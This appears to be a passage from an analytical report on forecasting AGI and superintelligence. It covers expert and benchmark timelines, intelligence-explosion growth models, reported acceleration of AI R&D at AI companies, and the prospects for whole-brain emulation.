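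The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did better but were still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. Todd, who sat on the same panel, gave AI only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

These errors are a reason to move survey dates earlier, at least for work whose results are easy to check. They are weaker evidence about the wider economy because, according to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output and employment so far.

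Experts' forecasts for AGI also seem to have changed oddly little. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. After a decade of rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still say 2050, although for a different definition. Other methods tend to give earlier dates. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), puts the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends in the 2030s.

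#### Benchmark trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so its scores show how quickly AI is improving at what those problems measure and can reveal a bad forecast within months. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

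A trend in scores cannot show which score amounts to AGI. The AI Futures Project previously used time horizons to forecast the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group called this method seriously flawed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite number of hours would be enough.

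Benchmarks based on ordinary jobs are more relevant, but they have the same difficulty. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) uses more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

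The standard was work of "minimally sufficient" quality, far below the 90th percentile, so this is less close to AGI than it sounds. Errors also build up when one task depends on another. If a job needs ten tasks in a row and AI succeeds at each one 88% of the time, it completes all ten only 28% of the time unless somebody catches the mistakes. At 97%, it completes them 74% of the time.

#### Real work

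The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it uses projects that clients had already paid for. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so the rise to 41.3% took about a year. This is strong evidence that AI is getting better at work people will pay for, but it does not mean that AI is 41.3% of the way to AGI, because the remaining projects may be much harder. Freelance projects also leave out a large part of most jobs, such as persuading colleagues or taking responsibility for a budget over several years.

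Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up people who already use it. The AI Futures Project now prefers this method for dating the automated coder. It assumes that AI's contribution, meaning the speed-up factor minus one, doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the contribution doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the contribution must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

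The date depends heavily on the starting factor, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff reported an average factor of 4 in a survey, which brings the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found factors as low as 1.04, which pushes the date back to spring 2030, although METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

### From a median to a distribution

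With evidence this uncertain, a single year is a misleading answer. The panel's figures show how much it hides. Its experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% removes the assumption:

| By the end of | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|
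| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2099 | 80% |

By this calculation, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. The estimate is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. Some newspapers report that "experts expect AGI by 2050", but these experts thought it slightly less likely than not by that year.

Treating a median as a deadline is a worse mistake. An official who prepared for 2050 would be ignoring a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives by 2039. If AGI had not arrived by 2051, the forecast would not be wrong, since it gave that outcome a 60% chance.

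People also confuse the median with the most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

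In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) separates two steps in turning many people's answers into one distribution: fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. Both involve judgement. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail into the future, to the three points that each researcher gave, and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution assumes the milestone will eventually happen, so this method cannot represent the view that it may never come.

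Averaging experts' probabilities is still better than averaging their predicted years. If one group is confident that AGI will arrive in 2028 and another in 2050, the average is 2039, a year in which neither group expects it to arrive. In Murphy and colleagues' data, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

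A forecaster who uses a model should also allow for the model being wrong. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### Updating the forecast

Writing down in advance what would change a forecast makes it harder to explain away a surprise. The AI Futures Project does this unusually well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they later raised that figure to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

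The change in November was larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at under 4%. They were right to revise their dates after a surprise that large. But the revised dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. If later measurements are near 1.3, the case for 2027 will be much weaker.

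### Forecasters with an interest

Many of the people who know most about AI also have a stake in what others believe about it. Anthropic's employees work for a company that benefits when investors and customers expect rapid progress. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and an early date for AGI makes that more urgent. These interests are a reason to check their track record, which is better than sceptics might expect. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, who had no product to sell, underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

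Anthropic's employees may also expect more from AI because they have seen it do more. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of them say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But people who believe in a product may also exaggerate how much time it saves them.

An interested party can influence a result through its methods as well as its opinions. Park reports that Anthropic's researchers put each person's answers into the company's own economic model, which produced median economic growth for 2030 of 17.1% from the staff's answers and 5.4% from the public's. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked people for their growth forecasts directly, and the median was 2.5% a year in every group, including employees of AI companies. The surveys used different samples and questions, but the model probably accounts for part of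 the gap, because the public's figure from the model is more than double the public's direct forecast.

A vague prediction from an interested party is especially hard to judge, because its author can later claim that almost any outcome fits. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction precisely enough to be proved false, describes the progress it would require along the way, and concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

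## Estimating the time from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasting superintelligence requires estimating both when AGI will arrive and how long the takeoff from AGI will last. If AGI arrives in 2030, superintelligence might follow within a year or only after several decades. The gap depends mainly on how much faster AI improves once AI does the research. Past test scores are a poor guide to this speedup because human researchers did most of the work behind them. Analysts instead model the feedback between AI and AI research, and look for data to set the models' parameters.

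AI may begin to accelerate its own progress before AGI arrives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) predicts that companies will automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that have detailed data on it. This acceleration might therefore begin while AI is still worse than people at diplomacy. By the time AI met a strict definition of AGI, it might already be superhuman in most fields. An estimate of takeoff time should therefore state whether it counts from AGI or from the automation of AI research. Most published models count from the automation of AI research.

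### How the feedback works

If a company trains a model that can do everything its own researchers do, it can run many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how much work those copies could do. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI models produce roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Together, these figures imply a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the tokens-per-task figure is wrong by a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

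This calculation assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than today's models. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn that the first such models might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

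The copies look for better ways to build AI. Some of their discoveries reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same computers can run more copies, and others make each copy a better researcher. The next round of research starts with more and better researchers, but they will have used up the easiest ideas, so the next discovery takes more work.

Eth and Davidson show how these two effects compete by imagining a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software, after which the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight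 months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the number of AGIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

### A growth model with three outcomes

Sandberg discusses an equation for the growth of knowledge that describes the same contest:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the ability of AI, X′ is how fast it rises, and g sets the overall pace. The research feedback exponent φ combines the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of X takes longer than the last if φ is below 1, the same time if φ is exactly 1, and less time if φ is above 1.

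Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 1 per year. After t years:

- with φ = 0.5, X = (1 + t/2)²
- with φ = 1, X = e^t
- with φ = 1.5, X = (1 − t/2)^−2

| Years after the start | X if φ = 0.5 | X if φ = 1 | X if φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | No finite value |

After three months the curves differ by only about 3%, too little to detect in real data on AI. But X takes about 61 years to grow a thousandfold if φ is 0.5, seven years if φ is 1, and just under two years if φ is 1.5.

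The formula for φ = 1.5 breaks down at two years, when the bracket reaches zero. Something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy or a limit on how good software can get, must slow growth before then, so the formula does not predict that AI will become infinitely capable. Sandberg quotes a paper co-written by the physicist Didier Sornette, according to which such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

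Some economists have ruled out any value of φ above 1 because it would make knowledge infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever to be useful. Biologists can describe the early growth of bacteria in a dish with an exponential curve, even though the bacteria will run out of food.

It is less clear what X should measure. Many recent models use software efficiency, since doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, had already separated an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. The difference matters because a million mediocre researchers might never find what one outstanding researcher would. Ord treats the labour model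 as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

### How strong the feedback might be

Eth and Davidson measure the feedback by the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in capacity when the total research ever done on it doubles. "Software" covers everything except the chips, including training methods and data. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, then φ = 2 − 1/r, so r values of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to φ values of 0, 1 and 1.5.

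Researchers can estimate r before AI has automated anything, by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement it produced. Epoch AI, a research group, put r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these estimates leave out. Including fine-tuning and similar techniques might double r, and counting new abilities as well as old ones achieved with less computing power might double it again. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, which would not be the case if only software were improving.

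That range runs from linear growth to the case that breaks down after two years. The result also depends on the upward adjustments, which rest mostly on judgement. Without them, the same cut for fixed hardware would lower the image-recognition estimate from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would fizzle out.

Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. Suppose software takes one month to double when AI first automates all AI research. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress becomes much slower. With r at 3, the same doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If a thirtyfold improvement were enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, the takeoff would last less than a year in both cases.

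More recent estimates are a little higher. Chan and colleagues use work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate the exponent as φ = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so φ is 1.39. If software takes 4.5 months to double at first, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

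The 17-month estimate warrants caution for two reasons. First, the 90% ranges for two of the three areas include values of r well below 1, at which progress would slow down. Second, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes the rate of discovery 2.6 times as high. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months.

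### Three loops and three explosions

Software may not need to do everything by itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could improve AI:

- **Software:** AI finds better training methods, data and ways of using models. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months.
- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips. Manufacturers then need many months to adapt their factories and produce a stock of the new chips.
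- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more chip factories, including the mines and machines that supply them. A new factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design and finally factory work, so it distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion. It measures the possible size of each in effective compute, the amount of computing power that would give the same result without the software improvements.

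| Type of explosion | Loops it needs | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | All three | About 90% | 10^23 times with energy captured on Earth |

These percentages are rough judgements and assume that AI has already automated the work and that no war or regulation interferes. They rise down the table because each type adds another source of feedback. The delays also get longer down the table, so the explosion most likely to accelerate would also start most slowly.

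The length of a takeoff therefore depends on which type occurs. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which only the full-stack explosion works. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerates as robots build more factories. In a bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves roughly a thousandfold, then stalls until better or more plentiful chips restart growth. If a thousandfold improvement is enough for superintelligence, this bumpy takeoff could be over within months; otherwise, it could last for years.

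*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models technological and economic feedback loops together. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedbacks are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

Suppose that doubling all research brings 0.7 doublings in software efficiency and 0.5 doublings in chip performance. Neither alone is enough to accelerate progress, but the number of automated researchers depends on both, so it doubles 1.2 times and progress accelerates.

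In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. As with Sandberg's equation, some factor outside the model must limit growth by then.

### The case against rapid growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the assumption that rapid growth in machine intelligence would last long enough to produce superintelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves until they were thousands of times more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

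Thorstad's criticism works well against older arguments. He argues that Chalmers's comparison of Alan Turing with an average person covers a single moment at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that the gains would continue over many generations of machines.

Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, where he expected the first brain emulation to improve quickly once engineers simplified its model of the brain. Thorstad accepts that some early improvements might come easily, but sees no reason for them to continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom himself thought that returns might soon diminish.

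The newer models have more evidence behind them. Recent software improvements alone have doubled the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, much faster than the two-year doubling in Thorstad's example. But training efficiency is not a measure of intelligence, and the doublings happened while companies were buying more chips every year.

#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad next objects that research becomes less productive as a field matures. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to the approval of more than 40 new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips shows a similar decline in productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but only because chip makers increased their research effort about 18-fold.

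Declining research productivity, as seen in chips, does not by itself rule out an explosion. The 18-fold increase in research effort on chips is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of transistors. That puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. Eth and Davidson report a similar figure for the chips used in AI, though r may be much lower for AI software.

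#### Bottlenecks

A single slow step can hold back a whole process. Thorstad points out that if AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. If the share of work that AI cannot do falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. But according to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

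Most people who study a software explosion worry that computing power will be a bottleneck, because a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to run their experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers may eventually train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. They add that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

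The reply that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments fails if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, because better software also lets companies train larger models. The limited evidence that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that a software explosion is impossible in that case. The reply about small experiments is therefore more important, but nobody knows how far researchers can extrapolate from them.

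Computing power and software grew at the same time, so their effects are also hard to separate. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may therefore count gains from having more chips as gains from research. Some software improvements also depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power but relatively small ones in runs that use little. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical data suggest.

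#### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers a company has. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. It could also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

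Ord shows that an infinite explosion would require the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it is very unlikely to shrink that far. If the generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential.

Such exponential growth could still be very fast. If each round takes three months and doubles the ability of AI, a thousandfold improvement takes two and a half years. If each round takes one month, the same improvement takes ten months. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the singularity in the equations but not a takeoff of less than a year.

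#### Physical limits and intelligence

Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes the chip harder to power without overheating. These limits are real, but AI might improve greatly in an intelligence explosion before reaching them. Forethought estimates that an early human-level AI might need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Its estimate that software could improve by a further factor of ten million after closing that gap is little more than a guess.

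His last objection is that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in Elo ratings, which measure players' strength. Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress looks linear in Elo points and exponential in odds.

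Linear growth in Elo is not evidence of fast progress, and Ord's reply shows that it is not evidence of slow progress either. Thorstad is right to ask what people mean when they call a machine a thousand times more intelligent. The most useful measure of ability in a model of takeoff is how much AI research a system can do, because that determines how soon its successor arrives.

### Evidence from inside the companies

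AI companies have recently automated much more of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, adds that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take the company's staff days.

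The companies supplied these figures, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper. Some independent evidence is consistent with the figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a public benchmark on which AI reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But progress is uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced employees can complete in hours or days.

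If AI did 26% of the research work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI does help with the rest, so the true speed-up is probably larger. How quickly AI's share is growing matters more, because a share of 90% would make research ten times as fast under the same assumptions.

The most direct measurement of a speed-up is METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

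The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all companies reduced it to 1.4. The measurement also covers mainly well-specified tasks, at which AI does best. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

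A new method can speed up AI progress once without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. This earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

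METR (2026) criticised the small sample and wording of Anthropic's survey on how much faster its employees work with AI, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately. Even accurate answers would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disagrees, guessing in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers five times as fast would be enough.

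That guess is also hard to reconcile with the 17-month estimate. With a λ of 1.40, five times as much research labour would produce discoveries more than nine times as fast, not twice as fast. Part of the gap exists because overall progress also depends on buying more chips, which faster research does not speed up. The rest may exist because experiments already slow researchers down, in which case the models overstate how much a larger automated workforce would achieve.

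Informed people draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Ord said in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin that self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He spoke before METR published its findings, but his reasons concern the later stages of the feedback, and an early doubling of speed is little evidence about those.

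### What to measure

The length of the takeoff depends heavily on whether successive doublings of AI's research capacity speed up or slow down. Suppose that the first doubling takes three months, and that superintelligence requires a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. If every doubling takes three months, the takeoff lasts two and a half years. If each takes 25% less time than the last, it lasts about eleven months. If each takes 35% longer, it lasts nearly 14 years.

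Requiring a millionfold improvement for superintelligence adds less than a month to the takeoff if each doubling takes less time than the last. If every doubling takes the same time, the takeoff doubles to five years, and if each takes longer than the last, it lasts nearly three centuries. Analysts who expect progress to slow therefore need a more precise capability threshold for superintelligence than those who expect it to accelerate.

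The most informative measurement would be whether successive doublings get shorter while chips and human staff stay fixed. No company is likely to stop buying chips for the sake of an experiment, but it could estimate the effect by comparing projects with different amounts of computing power. Several other measurements would help to explain the result:

| Measurement | Sign of a fast takeoff | Sign of a slow takeoff |
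|---|---|---|
| Time for software to double in capacity, with chips and staff fixed | Gets shorter | Gets longer |
| Size of useful experiments | Small tests predict the results of large training runs | Tests must grow along with the largest runs |
| Time to train and deploy a successor | Falls to weeks or days | Stays at several months |
| Research tasks that still need people | Become fewer with each model | Stay the same from model to model |
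| Progress on work that is hard to check | Keeps up with progress in coding and mathematics | Levels off |

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, since estimates of r depend on it. Ord recommends that they also report generation times, with separate figures for a model's initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

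Some measures of AI progress can look dramatic but provide little information. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating, but Ord shows that it would never reach a singularity, even if the pattern continued forever. Time horizons can also mislead, because a model that never made a mistake on a certain kind of office task would have an infinite time horizon on it but might still be unable to come up with a new scientific idea.

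Outsiders can make few of these measurements because the companies own the necessary data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Public evidence may also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

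## Identifying the pathway: machine intelligence, brain emulation or enhanced people

Machine intelligence, whole-brain emulation and human enhancement are possible pathways to superintelligence. Enhancement would make living people more capable through genetics, drugs or implants. People sometimes ask whether technology will bring superintelligence or whole-brain emulation, but this confuses a level of ability with a way of reaching it. An emulated brain might become superintelligent, or it might never become more capable than the person it came from.

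Each pathway depends on different equipment and gives power to different people, so an analyst deciding what to monitor or protect needs to identify the pathway. Machine intelligence is far ahead of the other two. Brain emulation still deserves careful study, partly because Chalmers based his case for human-level AI mainly on it, and partly because some people hope that a copied human would be safer than a trained machine.

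### How to copy a brain

An emulation project would start by preserving a brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. Nobody knows how to scan a living brain in enough detail, and the methods that work destroy the tissue, so the person would have to have died already or agree to die in the process.

The next step is to scan the brain. Technicians usually cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to about twenty times its size with a polymer like the one in nappies, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out the connections between neurons. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

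Researchers must then turn the map into a working model by giving each neuron an equation. In a common simple model, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. If each signal adds 4 units and the threshold is 10, three signals in quick succession make the neuron fire, but three signals spread over a second may not, because the charge leaks away in between. A connectome gives the number of connections but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers must measure these in living neurons or infer them from the cells' structure and chemistry. They also need rules for how connections change as the brain learns.

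Finally, a computer runs all the equations together in very short time steps and passes signals between the neurons. The model needs a real or virtual body that turns its output into movement and feeds sights and sounds back in.

A program can imitate a person without emulating their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The report calls the diary model a simulation because it matches some outputs without reproducing the processes that caused them.

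### The 2008 roadmap and Sandberg's forecast

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the first detailed plan for emulation in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They estimated how much computing power a human brain would need in real time at various levels of detail:

| What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons that fire or stay silent | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
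| Concentrations of chemicals in each part as well | 10^25 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performs a little over 4 × 10^17 operations per second, so emulating a brain at the simplest level would take two or three such machines, and the next level would take about 25,000. No conceivable improvement in chips would make the last level practical. The experts who helped with the roadmap leaned towards the electrical level, but nobody has shown which details a faithful copy can leave out.

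*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) turns this uncertainty into a forecast by drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and counting how often each result occurs. In each of 100,000 simulations, Sandberg drew a level of detail for the emulation, a budget of between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for the falling price of computing that eventually flattens out. Together these gave the year in which a project could afford the hardware. He also drew a year within the next three decades for serious scanning research to begin, and then the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrives when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready.

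If emulation arrives at all, the median date was 2064, with a 25% chance by 2053 and a 75% chance by 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 was only 2.4%. In a fifth of the futures, computers never became good enough. Hardware was the last piece to arrive in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used another set of data on computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common last piece and the share of futures without adequate computers rose to 51%.

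Sandberg warned that his model mostly combines his own guesses, and the guess about neuroscience is the weakest. He assumed that researchers can learn to interpret a scan, and he used a wide range of dates for when they will, because nobody can say how hard an unsolved scientific problem is until it is nearly solved. The model is more useful for showing how the order of discoveries affects the outcome than for its median date.

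### What the fly, mouse and human models lack

Since then, hardware has become less of an obstacle and neuroscience more of one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data. Researchers have not yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest they have come is about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, in recordings too slow to catch single signals.

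Mapping has gone better. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) describes a map of all 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The work took 44 person-years, even with AI to trace the cells. Earlier maps covered a female fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons, and researchers at Berkeley used one in 2024 to build a model of the whole brain. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. They had given every neuron the same electrical properties, so the wiring alone must carry a good deal of information.

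In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and the resulting fly walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited result. A handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, steer separate programs that engineers had already trained to walk like a fly. The visual system has almost no effect on the fly's behavior. The simulation largely omits learning, hunger and hormones.

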